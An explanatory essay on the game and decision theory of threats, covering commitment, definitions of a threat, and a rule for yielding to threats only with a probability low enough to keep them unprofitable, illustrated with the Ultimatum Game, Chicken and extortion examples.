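# How agents should respond to threats: yielding, negotiation and the incentive to threaten

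## Threats, ultimatums and commitments: the background

A threat is a declared plan to harm someone unless they meet a demand, where carrying out the plan would also leave the threatener worse off. How an agent should respond to threats is a question in both game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and decision theory, which asks what it is rational for a single agent to do. Strategists studied the question intensively in the early Cold War. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have taken it up, and some of them worry about threats that AI systems might make or receive.

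Suppose a small firm receives a letter demanding $10,000 and threatening a lawsuit if the firm does not pay. The claim is nearly worthless in court. Suing would cost the sender (the threatener) $20,000 in fees, and defending the suit would cost the firm (the target) $30,000. If the firm believes the letter, yielding saves it $20,000 now. But other claimants may hear that the firm pays. Paying two more such demands would use up the saving, and paying a third would leave the firm worse off than if it had fought the first suit and so deterred the others.

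*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion more or less harmful, ranks this invitation to further extortion as the strongest effect on the target's side and suggests it may be one reason so many people feel that one should not give in. The threatener's reputation is also at stake. Carrying out a threat makes the next one more believable and may earn a member of the mafia respect, while backing down has the opposite effect. The essay's guess is that the reputational effects of carrying out a threat are bad for the threatener in most cases.

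If an agent always yields to threats, others can expect to gain by threatening it. Never yielding removes that incentive, but the agent then suffers the full harm whenever someone carries out a threat anyway. Much of the debate is about whether any policy avoids both problems.

### Two games

In the Ultimatum Game, an experimenter puts up $10 for two people who will play only once. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. The offer is an ultimatum, a take-it-or-leave-it demand over how to divide a gain. The game has the same basic structure as any bargain between a lone buyer and a lone seller with no market price. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains why logic alone does not settle such bargains. Both sides would rather deal than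 walk away at any price within some range. At each of those prices, at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and the other side knows it.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to hold course or swerve. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second is the second driver's.

| | Second driver holds course | Second driver swerves |
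|---|---|---|
| **First driver holds course** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **First driver swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better by holding course if he expects the other to swerve (5 rather than 0), and by swerving if he expects the other to hold course (−1 rather than −100). Each therefore wants to be the one who holds course while the other swerves. If neither can commit to a choice beforehand, the game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) in which each driver holds course with probability 5/104, a little under 5%. The expected payoff is then 5 × 99/104 − 100 × 5/104 for holding course and −1 × 5/104 for swerving, both about −0.05. A driver who could commit to holding course, and let the other driver know it, would get 5.

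### Why a costly threat is hard to believe

A threat works only if the target believes it. Backward induction is the usual way to test whether a rational target should believe it. This means working out what the player who moves last would choose at that point, then reasoning back from there to the first move.

In the Ultimatum Game, the responder moves last. A purely self-interested responder accepts an offer of $1 because refusing it would leave her with nothing. A proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $9. The responder could threaten beforehand to refuse anything under $5, but carrying out the threat would cost her whatever she turned down, so the proposer has no reason to believe it. This argument relies on the strong assumption that each player cares only about the money and knows that the other does too.

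The letter to the firm fails in the same way. Once the firm has refused, the claimant would have to spend $20,000 on a suit that brings in almost nothing, so a claimant who cares only about money drops the matter. The firm can foresee this and ignore the letter, and a claimant who expects that never sends it. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that someone who makes a promise gives something up when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat does so when it fails.

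Some threats are credible because the threatener would want to carry them out. Slantchev gives a simplified version of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which the United States blockades the island, the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade, and the United States then decides whether to fight. The Americans would rather fight than back down from a direct challenge, and the Soviets know this, so they do not run the blockade. Schelling treats a threat of this kind as only a communication of one's own incentives. He is interested in threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, "either before the event or after". Such a threatener does have an incentive to bind himself to carry out the threat, because if it succeeds he will not have to. To do this he needs a commitment, which is a binding choice of future action that others can know about before they act.

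### Ways of making a threat believable

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a lecture he gave in March 1959, described four techniques. In his model the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish, and the threatener has to make punishment plausible enough that the victim complies. He can:

1. bind himself irrevocably;
2. put up a forfeit;
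3. make the victim unsure of what would be rational;
4. appear to be irrational, or, as Ellsberg said of Hitler, actually be so.

In Chicken, the standard way to commit oneself is to rip out the steering wheel in view of the other driver. A commenter in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online discussion of the book, adds that it helps to do so first. Schelling's own example is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, which leaves the other party with what Schelling, borrowing from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" of avoiding disaster. Slantchev's examples include armies that burn the bridges behind them, leaders who hand the decision to someone less tempted to back down, and machines that retaliate automatically. He also calculates the value of a commitment in a game with the same structure as Chicken but milder payoffs. A clash gives each side −5,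 and a one-sided retreat gives the winner 1 and the loser −1. A player without a commitment can expect −0.2, while one who burns a bridge first gets 1.

An automatic threat to retaliate deters only if the other side knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets build a doomsday device that will go off if anyone attacks them, but they do not tell the Americans. An automatic system sensitive enough to catch every attack will also sometimes respond to a false alarm, such as a falling satellite.

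A forfeit works by changing what the threatener would want to do when the time comes. Schelling imagines a man who is willing to pay $20,000 for a house and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he loses $5,000. Buying at $19,000 would gain him $1,000 on the house but lose him $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away, and the seller can see that. However, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A reputation is harder to cancel in this way. An insurance company can therefore threaten to sue over a minor accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because its reputation will affect how it fares in later accidents.

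A threatener may also bluff by persuading the target that carrying out the punishment would hurt the threatener very little, or that he mistakenly believes it would. Schelling illustrates irrationality with a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling adds his own device of dividing a large threat into small ones. Few recipients of foreign aid will believe that a donor would end all assistance over a minor abuse, but a donor can more easily carry out a small cut for each small abuse, and the first few cuts make the rest believable.

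Targets can use the same methods. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which in effect penalized yielding. The secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, so nobody gains by intimidating him. A target can also be obstinate, ignorant or out of reach, but Schelling stresses that this helps only if the threatener learns of it before he commits himself. If he is already bound, both sides lose. Both may then want to undo the commitment but fail, because different ways of undoing it favour different sides. The importance of moving first also leads to what recent writers call a commitment race, in which each agent hurries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done.

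### What different decision theories do with one dollar

Forfeits and missing steering wheels are external devices that commit an agent to an action. Some decision theorists think that an agent could get much the same benefit from its way of reasoning alone. The $1 offer shows where they disagree with the standard view.

In causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent picks the option that causes the best expected outcome. Once the proposer has offered $1, refusing it cannot cause a better offer. The causal agent therefore takes the dollar, and a proposer who knows this will offer no more.

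Logical decision theory is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. One member is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, devised with Nate Soares. Its defenders often cite Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a selfish man is stuck in a desert without his wallet. A driver who can tell whether he is lying offers to take him to his hotel if he will pay $10 on arrival. A causal agent would gain nothing by paying once he reached the hotel, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert. An agent who follows functional decision theory treats the driver's prediction and his own later payment as depending on the same decision. He chooses to pay, so the driver gives him the ride.

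Now suppose that the proposer in the Ultimatum Game chose an offer by predicting how this responder would reply. The responder's decision then affects both the prediction and the actual reply. Such a proposer offers more to a responder who would refuse $1, so the logical agent refuses $1. If a machine had picked the $1 at random, refusing would have no influence on the offer, and the same agent would accept.

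Updatelessness is one answer to the objection that a responder who has already seen the $1 offer can no longer influence the proposer's forecast. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation. Before the offer, refusing $1 is a better policy than accepting it, because a proposer who foresees the refusal will not offer $1. The updateless agent therefore refuses even after seeing the offer. If the proposer has forecast wrongly, the agent gets nothing.

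Against a causal proposer who predicts perfectly, an updateless responder does best with a policy of refusing any offer under $9. The proposer predicts this, so it offers $9 and keeps $1. The responder doesn't need a sense of fairness to adopt this policy. It is much less clear what happens when both players are updateless, since each would like the other to adapt to its policy.

### Where the present debate comes from

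The current round of argument began with *Planecrash*, a very long work of fiction that Yudkowsky, under the pen name Iarwain, wrote with lintamande as a series of forum posts. Its hero, Keltham, lectures on the mathematics of cooperation in a medieval fantasy world. He comes from dath ilan, an invented society that pays large rewards for teaching children the subject at ever earlier ages. Yudkowsky holds that one should not respond to threats, because responding encourages them, but that one should keep commitments that deter others from doing harm. A reviewer of *Planecrash* doubts that anyone has worked out the mathematics that would tell the two apart. The reviewer cites the Eisenhower administration's threat of nuclear retaliation if the Soviets took West Berlin, which an American could call deterrence and a Russian could call a threat.

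Mikhail Samin's *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (September 2024) took up a rule from the novel for dividing sweets among children. Under the rule, a player accepts an unfair split only some of the time, just rarely enough that the other player does not gain by demanding it. Samin proposed responding to threats and commitments in the same way, so that an agent could usually give in without creating an incentive to threaten it. He told one reader that he was mainly thinking of AI systems and other sophisticated agents, though he thought the rule also applied to human bargaining.

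The replies under the post raised most of the questions debated since. One reader asked whether there was a formal version of logical decision theory from which Samin's results would follow. Another recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party that this was an open problem, which is thin evidence, but nobody in the exchange supplied a derivation. Another critic argued that if a target gains by fixing its policy regardless of what threateners do, a threatener likewise gains by fixing its own regardless of what targets do. One commenter wanted to stop talking about "incentivizing" altogether, because they found shaping another agent's incentives somewhat manipulative, and preferred negotiation that helps each side make an informed choice. Several readers also disagreed about which demands count as threats.

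## What counts as a threat

A bank that writes "pay your mortgage or we will repossess your house" makes a demand and says it will do harm if refused, as a robber does. A borrower who ignored the letter on the principle that one should never give in to threats would lose the house. The principle is of little use without a definition of "threat" that separates the bank from the robber, and writers on the subject have used at least three.

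### Cost, purpose and baseline

Under the definition used so far, which is also the usual one in game theory, Alice threatens Bob when she says she will do Y if he does X, and Y would hurt both of them. The threat should stop Bob if he believes she will do Y if he does X, believes she won't if he complies, and would lose more from Y than he would gain from X. Because Y would hurt Alice too, Bob has reason to believe she won't do it if he complies, whereas someone who gained from hurting him would have no reason to stop. These are also the threats that interested Schelling.

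The cost definition has trouble with threateners who have changed their own incentives. Schelling's house buyer, once he has made his bet, would rather walk away than pay more, and the insurance company may gain more in reputation from a lawsuit than it spends on lawyers. By this definition neither is making a threat, even though the bet and the lawsuit are both meant to change what other people do.

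The purpose definition covers both. Under it, a harm is a threat if the threatener would have no reason to inflict it except to change someone's behaviour. Suppose a company tells its vendor to cut prices by 5% within a month or lose the account. If the company has found a cheaper supplier, it will leave whether or not the message has any effect. If it is only hoping for a discount and would hate to follow through, it is making a threat. Samin took a similar view when a reader raised the mortgage example. He agreed that people who act in their own best interests are not threatening anyone, so long as nobody shaped those interests beforehand to extract something.

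In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each with a baseline. A threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes the consequences of complying better. But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what people would predict, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating anyone.

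People can agree on a predictive baseline without agreeing about rights. They can also argue that a demand is wrong because it is a threat, which would be circular if they had to judge the demand wrong before calling it a threat. However, under this baseline, someone who harms others regularly enough can present his next act of extortion as a favour, because the harm was already expected. A moral baseline avoids this problem, but it makes every dispute about rights a dispute about what counts as a threat. It also implies, oddly, that warning a thief of a just penalty does not threaten him, even if it frightens him.

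Nozick's own solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him. If an addict's usual dealer suddenly refuses to sell unless the addict beats someone up, the dealer is also making a threat, because the addict would prefer the usual sale. This is so even though nobody is morally required to supply drugs. Both answers are plausible, but anyone applying the test still has to know what morality requires, so it doesn't settle the moral dispute.

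### Warnings, promises and offers

Schiller's *Is that a threat?* analyses a verbal threat as an attempt to make someone accept that the game has changed, so that the action she would like best is now likely to bring retaliation. He uses a textbook example in which Big Monkey chooses whether to wait or climb, and then Little Monkey chooses. If Big Monkey waits and Little Monkey climbs, Big Monkey gets 9 and Little Monkey gets 1. If Big Monkey climbs and Little Monkey waits, they get 4 each, and if both wait they get nothing. Big Monkey will normally wait, because it knows that Little Monkey would rather climb for 1 than wait for 0. But if Little Monkey can convince Big Monkey that it will wait no matter what, Big Monkey does better to climb for 4.

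On this account, a speaker can make a threat even if he would lose nothing by retaliating. A sadist who would enjoy the violence can still threaten people, and his enjoyment gives them more reason to believe him. This is closer to ordinary speech than the definition that requires retaliation to leave the speaker worse off.

Schiller holds that a warning gives someone information about the game she is already playing. If you start across a rope bridge and I shout that it will break, I am warning you. If Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza, she is threatening him. If Luke tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke is usually only warning him, because Luke does not control what Wedge does.

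Threats are hard to distinguish from warnings when speakers describe their own future behaviour. In a variant of the bridge example, I realize that I am going to push you off if you cross, and I tell you because you don't know this. Schiller thinks it relevant that I will still have a choice after you step onto the bridge, but he accepts that the line can blur. He informally asked people whether "Trespassers will be shot" was a threat or a warning, and opinions were mixed. Someone who says "I'm going home" after being outvoted on which film to see may be trying to get the film changed, or he may be leaving because he left the oven on.

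A promise commits the speaker to doing something that helps the hearer and that the speaker would otherwise have reason not to do. Many threats depend on a promise to spare the victim if she complies. A victim has no reason to hand over her money if she expects the robber to shoot her anyway, and a robber who would be safer without a witness will find it hard to convince her that he won't shoot. An offer is a promise made in exchange for something, and the hearer can turn it down without being worse off than before.

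*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky on why the difference matters in practice: an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. This suggests a rough test for a threat, which is whether the hearer would have been better off if the speaker had known that she could not hear him. The traveller on the weak bridge would not have been, and neither would the vendor whose customer has found a cheaper supplier. But someone facing a gunman who has to work himself into a rage before he can shoot probably would have been, because the gunman would have seen no point in working himself up and would probably have left.

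### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to seven cases, with a separate column for each version of the baseline.

| Case | Does the harm cost the threatener? | Is its only purpose to change behaviour? | Is it worse than what would have happened? | Is it worse than what ought to have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robber | Yes, if he would rather run than shoot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
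| "Pay the mortgage or we repossess" | No, the lender recovers money | No | No, repossession normally follows default | No, if the loan was fair |
| Rent and eviction | No, if another tenant will pay | No, if the landlord wants to re-let | No | No, unless the tenant has a right to stay |
| Taxes and criminal punishment | Usually, in the single case | Partly | No, where the law is settled | Only if the law is unjust |
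| Bandits who would profit from raiding anyway | No | No | No, the raid was coming | Yes |
| Boulder that rolls by nature | No threatener | No | No | No |
| Boulder that someone pushed to make a driver swerve | Perhaps the pusher, never the boulder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cost definition may not cover even armed robbery, the most familiar kind of threat. Suppose the robber has broken into a house and the owner resists. If the neighbours would hear a shot, the robber would rather run. But if the owner could identify him and send him to prison, he might rather shoot, and his threat would then not meet the definition. It does count as a threat if we compare shooting with never having broken in. It also counts under the purpose definition, provided that the definition covers people who put themselves in a position where they will want to do harm, because the robber created the danger in order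 to get the money.

The landlord has no such plan. Samin thinks a tenant should pay because the landlord would otherwise want the flat for someone who pays, not because the landlord is using eviction to get rent out of this tenant. A landlord who would leave the flat empty for a year to warn the other tenants would be making a threat.

One of Samin's readers described taxation as a mixture of willing trade, a solution to a collective action problem and a threat. The proportions vary. In the medieval world of *Planecrash*, the authorities crucify people who do not pay, which makes sense only if fear brings in more tax. Samin divides criminal punishment in a similar way. Prison can stop an offender from committing more crimes, which is a reason to use it even if it deters nobody else. Punishment that exists only to deter is a threat, and he thinks it would not work on smarter agents. Another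 reader objected that the state has good reason to punish one offender as an example to the rest, so a clever individual should still take the penalty seriously. That is sound advice for a lone taxpayer, whose refusal will not change the state's policy. The penalty is still a threat, but it can be sensible to give in to some threats.

In one example, bandits demand half of a village's wheat and would gain by killing the farmers and taking all of it. Some readers of Yudkowsky concluded that these bandits are not making a threat in his sense, and that the farmers should hand over the wheat. A critic replied that this makes the policy much harder to follow than it sounds as a slogan. Bandits who would lose by fighting now have good reason to act like bandits who would gain, and the farmers must guess which kind they face. The cost and purpose definitions both depend on facts about the threatener,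 who may be hiding them.

Whether a boulder counts as a threat depends on what set it rolling. A driver should swerve to avoid a rock that has come loose from a hillside, because swerving does not cause more rocks to fall. If someone rolls rocks into the road because drivers swerve, then swerving does bring more of them, although the rock and its path may be exactly the same. Agents that gain an advantage by making themselves as unable to change course as a boulder are a harder problem for any policy of refusal.

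### Is refusing a low offer a threat?

A responder in the Ultimatum Game might announce, "I will reject any offer below half." A post on the online forum LessWrong is titled *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, and readers were commenting on it in July 2026. One comment linked to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an earlier post about Yudkowsky's way of dealing with unfair splits.

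The case for calling the announcement a threat is strong. Refusing an offer of $4 costs the responder $4 and the proposer $6, as the cost definition requires. The responder refuses only to influence what proposers offer, and she would take the same $4 from a machine that picked it at random. If she would otherwise have accepted any offer, her policy also leaves a greedy proposer worse off. Refusing only some of the time reduces the expected harm, but it is still the same kind of harm. Little Monkey, which gives up 1 to stop Big Monkey from taking 9, is in much the same position, and Schiller calls what it does a threat.

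In the passage that *Probabilistic Negotiation* reproduces, Yudkowsky replies that the arrangement is meant to keep either side from expecting to gain by distorting its own estimate of what is fair, and "isn't about retaliation". The responder removes the proposer's gain from demanding a $6 to $4 split, but doesn't try to destroy everything he hoped to get. A proposer who asks for half loses nothing, whereas a robber's victim loses her money even if she obeys. One reader of *Planecrash* suggested a more general criterion, that a threat is an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational agents could get, by making sure that the others get less. By this criterion, insisting on $9 would be a threat, but insisting on half would not.

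On this reply, the refusal has the structure of a threat but is excused because the baseline is an even split. A responder who insists on $9 can argue the same way. He too is only removing the gain from a demand he considers unfair, the proposer's demand for $5. He may also have altered himself so that he would truly rather get nothing than accept less than $9, in which case he can say he is only informing the proposer of a move he has already made. But a proposer can alter himself in the same way, and if the two meet, both will get nothing.

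Honest disagreement about what is fair also causes trouble. If a proposer sincerely believes that $4.99 is a fair offer and the responder refuses anything below $5, each loses about $5 over a one-cent difference. Sometimes it is also unclear what the two sides are dividing. Suppose a silk merchant meets a series of highwaymen, and at each meeting either side can burn the silk if they fail to agree. An even split sounds fair each time, but after three meetings the merchant has only an eighth of his silk left.

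Even without a neutral standard of fairness, refusing to deal with someone is different from harming him. A responder who turns down an offer leaves the proposer with nothing, which is what he would have had if the two had never met. A highwayman who burns the silk leaves the merchant much worse off than if they had never met, so he is making a threat whether he asks for half the silk or 1% of it. A man who has influence with the gangs along the next 20 miles of road and asks for a share in return for safe passage may be selling a real service, if he did not create the danger himself.

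This criterion works well for one-off sales. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* compares the game to selling a car to someone who seems determined to pay no more than $5,300, a price that would give the seller only a tenth of the gain from the sale. If either party walks away, the seller still has the car. The criterion works less well for another of Arbital's examples, a union that can shut down a company. The union and the company already depend on each other, so it is hard to work out what each would have had if they had never met, and the answer may be irrelevant.

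*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried the idea on his own employer. Before his annual review, he told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible rating: 100% for the highest, 90% for average, 70% for below average, and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. This was a threat on the cost and purpose definitions, because he was prepared to let the die make him leave a job he might have preferred to keep. It would have been a warning if the figures had only been estimates of how often people in his position find better jobs. Even as a threat, it was only a threat to stop dealing with the employer. He ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, and his boss took it well. A commenter predicted that in most workplaces people would see it as a nasty trick and stop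 trusting him.

Announcements may matter less than this debate implies. According to Arbital's summary of experiments on the Ultimatum Game, people almost always accept $5 and become more likely to refuse as the offer gets lower. A proposer who knows this has a reason to offer close to half even if the responder says nothing. *Credible Threats* (2025), a game theory paper, distinguishes threats that are messages from threats that are dangers built into the situation, and ordinary responders' tendency to refuse low offers looks like the second kind. In standard theory, a message sent before play leaves the players' payoffs unchanged, but the paper's theory also lets payoffs depend on what players believe. If they do, a responder who announces a minimum might come to dislike accepting less, so making the threat would make it more credible.

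### Deterrence

Yudkowsky's distinction between threats and deterrence must account for cases like West Berlin, where each side can call its own commitment deterrence and the other's a threat. One reader compared this to an irregular verb whose form depends on the speaker.

A moral test can't separate threats from deterrence here, because decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any values, including a robber's. Such a test would say that a robber who promises to blow up a bank unless he gets the money is making a threat, while a bank that adopts a policy of blowing up its own branches during robberies is deterring robbers. Asking who has thrown away the steering wheel, as in the game of chicken, doesn't help either, because an agent that follows functional decision theory can commit itself without any device. Another reader proposed that agents should not threaten others whose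 values are compatible with their own, which may be good advice but doesn't define a threat.

A baseline of carrying on as before works better. Someone who deters me will leave me alone if I do nothing new, while someone who extorts from me will make me worse off unless I do something for him. This works as long as both sides agree on what carrying on means, but in Chicken they have no such agreement. Both cars are already moving, and a driver who says "I will hold course" protects his own right of way and takes away the other driver's.

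A further problem is that a commitment to ignore all threats is itself a threat under both the cost and the purpose definitions. The agent commits to accept an outcome that is costly to itself and to the threatener, in order to change what threateners do. If a proposer who never gives in to threats under these definitions meets a responder who rejects any offer below half, he has to keep offering $1, and neither of them gets anything.

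The purpose definition is still the right one for asking whether yielding invites more threats, since yielding can only encourage harm that someone plans based on how they expect the target to respond. The cost to the threatener is useful evidence of that purpose, and it explains why carrying out a failed threat is so wasteful. But the purpose definition covers both the responder's minimum and the robber's demand, so an agent also needs a baseline if it is to accept the first and resist the second. When two agents are dividing a gain, the baseline is the split each considers fair. When one can harm the other, the baseline is what the target would have had without the threatener. A proposer who would have offered half anyway gives the responder nothing extra by meeting her minimum, but one who would otherwise have offered $1 has rewarded a threat.

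## Giving in some of the time: a rule that leaves threats unprofitable

A target yields when it does what a threatener demands on a particular occasion. Whether it rewards threats depends on its policy, meaning everything it would do in response to whatever others might do. A policy rewards threats if a threatener can expect to do better by threatening than by not threatening. A target can therefore yield most of the time without rewarding threats, as long as it refuses often enough, and unpredictably enough, to cancel what the threatener gains when it yields.

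Ordinary players of the Ultimatum Game come close to doing this. In one set of results that Arbital reports, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers and 79% of $4 offers. A proposer could therefore expect $4.80 from offering $5 and $4.74 from offering $4, so proposers gained nothing from the lower offer even though responders usually accepted it. Responders who scored high on a test of reflective thinking turned down less money, but they made low offers profitable. They accepted roughly 92% of $4 offers, which made a $4 offer worth $5.52 to the proposer, while a $5 offer was worth only $4.95.

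### The highest safe chance of yielding

Suppose a demander gets F from the fair split, G if he makes his demand and the target yields, and −C if he makes it and the target refuses. If the target yields with probability p, he can expect pG − (1 − p)C from making the demand. This is less than F as long as

p < (F + C)/(G + C).

The target should yield with a probability just under this limit. If G is no greater than F, the demander is asking for no more than his fair share and the target can agree. The limit depends only on how the demander's payoffs compare with each other, so the target does not have to measure the demander's gains against its own, although it may have to do so to decide what F is.

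In the Ultimatum Game, a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing, so C is zero. The table assumes that a fair split of the $10 is $5 each. For Chicken, it uses the payoffs given earlier and Samin's figure of 2 for the fair payoff, which is each driver's expected payoff if they toss a coin to decide who swerves.

| Demand | F | G | C | Chance of yielding | Demander expects | Target expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
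| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Just under 5/6 (83%) | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| Offer of $1 out of $10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | Just under 5/9 (56%) | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |
| Holding course in Chicken | 2 | 5 | 100 | Just under 102/105 (97%) | Just under 2 | About −4 |

In Chicken, a target who faces a driver committed to holding course gets −1 if she always swerves, −100 if she never swerves, and roughly −4 if she follows the rule. The rule's benefit comes from deterring threats. Every opponent who knows that she always swerves will hold course, so she gets −1 each time. If she follows the rule instead, opponents who take it into account do better by agreeing to the coin toss, which gives her 2. She still gets about −4 against opponents who hold course whatever her policy is.

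The responder has to accept a $4 offer with a probability below 5/6, because at exactly 5/6 the proposer expects $5 whether he offers $4 or $5, and has no reason to make the fair offer. Arbital suggests accepting an offer of q dollars with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. A proposer can then expect about $4.99 from offering $4 and $4.97 from offering $1, so greedier offers lower his expected payoff, but only by a few cents. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that published odds give an over-optimistic proposer an excuse to offer too little. A responder can increase the penalty by accepting low offers less often, but this also lowers her own expected payoff. If she accepts $4 only three times in four, the proposer expects $4.50 and she expects $3.

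She may also need a wider margin if proposers can't tell her apart from softer responders. In Arbital's example, most responders accept $3 70% of the time, which makes the offer worth $4.90 to the proposer, but a few "doves" accept it 90% of the time, which makes it worth $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 to everyone pays better than offering $5. If one in five were a dove, the others would have to accept $3 less than 67% of the time to make that offer unprofitable, although the formula would allow up to 71%.

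The rule also requires the responder to refuse $4 when the random draw comes out that way, even though she could have kept the money. In standard game theory, a proposer who offers $5 and a responder who follows the rule are in equilibrium, but backward induction rules out her refusals. A causal agent would need some outside commitment to make them believable. A logical agent can refuse $4 for the same reason that it refuses $1. This explains how such an agent could follow the rule, but does not derive the rule from logical decision theory. Arbital presents the rule as an informal suggestion of Yudkowsky's.

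### Four ways to answer a $4 offer

Before reading the solution, a reader of Samin's post worked out a different rule, which is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. A proposer who offers a share x can then expect x(1 − x) of the money, and so does best by offering half. The table compares this rule with Yudkowsky's and two simpler policies.

| Responder's policy | Chance of accepting $4 | Proposer expects from offering $4 | Responder expects from it | Proposer's best offer |
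|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any offer | 100% | $6.00 | $4.00 | $1 |
| Refuse anything below $5 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| Accept with probability equal to the share | 40% | $2.40 | $1.60 | $5, which succeeds half the time |
| Accept with probability just under 5/6 | 83% | Just under $5 | About $3.33 | $5 |

The reader's rule makes $5 the best offer. But taken literally, it also refuses half of all fair offers, so each side gets only $2.50 on average. Always accepting half or more would fix this, but the responder would still accept $1 only 10% of the time, compared with 55% under Yudkowsky's rule. Samin calls Yudkowsky's rule optimal because no policy can accept unfair offers more often without becoming exploitable.

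A proposer who knows the responder's policy and wants as much money as possible will offer $5 whether the responder refuses all low offers or only some of them. The two policies have different results only when someone makes a low offer anyway, because he has made a mistake, is stubborn or honestly disagrees about what is fair. The case for randomizing therefore depends on how often people make such offers.

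Proposers can use the same rule. If a responder insists on $6, Samin would have the proposer offer $6 with probability just under 5/6 and otherwise offer less and be refused. Arbital similarly recommends offering $9 no more than 55% of the time to a robot programmed to refuse anything lower. The robot then gets less than $5 on average, so nobody gains by building one.

A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder who can publish her acceptance probabilities first should stop at a fair split. She could, for instance, accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. That rule backfires because the proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds of the money, which she accepts only four times in nine, for an expected $2.96. But a greedy responder could do better by always accepting $9 and accepting any lower offer of q dollars with a probability just under 1/(10 − q).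 A causal proposer would then do best to offer $9. The formula works for any value of F, so using it doesn't show that the responder has chosen a fair one.

### Extortion with nothing to divide

A robber or blackmailer is not dividing a gain with his victim. If he would get nothing without the threat, F is zero and the limit becomes C/(G + C).

For example, the firm that received the worthless legal claim can pay just under two thirds of the time without making the threat profitable, because the sender demanded $10,000 and suing would cost him $20,000. The firm would lose about $16,700 per letter on average, compared with $10,000 if it always paid and $30,000 if it always fought. If the sender were a lawyer who could sue for $500, the firm could pay less than 5% of the time, and its average loss would rise to about $29,000. If suing cost the sender nothing, the firm could never pay.

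Samin says that a target following the rule gives in most of the time "in many games". That is true of Chicken, where the threatener would lose 20 times as much in a crash as he hopes to win, but not of extortion by someone who would lose little by carrying out his threat. Against such a threatener, a target following the rule almost never gives in.

The formula does not include the harm to the target. When suing costs the sender $20,000, the firm would have to refuse a third of the time even if defending the suit would cost it $3 million instead of $30,000. Its average loss would then be about $1 million per letter. The formula gives the highest chance of yielding that keeps threats unprofitable, but whether keeping them unprofitable is worth the loss depends on how many letters the firm's policy prevents.

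Bluffing lowers the limit further, because a sender who drops the matter when the firm refuses never pays his lawyers. If he would sue only half the time, a refusal costs him $10,000 on average, and the firm can pay just under half the time. If he would sue one time in ten, it can pay just under one time in six. In Chicken, a driver who intends to swerve at the last moment risks losing only 1, so the limit falls from 97% to 50%.

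The rule changes what a threatener wants the target to believe. Most targets find a threat more convincing if the threatener seems to lose little by carrying it out, but a target who follows the rule yields more often when she thinks that he would lose a great deal and would carry it out anyway. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate his losses, and she has a reason to discount what he tells her about them. Ellsberg thought that successful blackmail was an art that logic could not settle, because each side's estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective. The rule does not remove that difficulty, since the target must still estimate both C and the chance of a bluff.

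### From worse bargains to dice

Yudkowsky published an early version of the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. In his example, two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

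Suppose the second agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which would give the first 9 and the second 14. The first would gain by accepting, since it would otherwise get 8. But if it accepted, every agent that could read its code would make it the same offer. Yudkowsky thought it should refuse.

He then considered an agent that honestly believes the fair result is 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself. If the first agent accepted this, the other would get more than 12 and so be rewarded for its self-serving idea of fairness. But the first agent could safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both would do worse than under the equal split but better than with 8 each. Yudkowsky's informal principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if it leaves both sides worse off than a fair one. An agent could prepare a list of such bargains, starting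 with the one it considers fair, each worse for both sides than the last. If the other agent did the same, they could usually meet somewhere in the middle.

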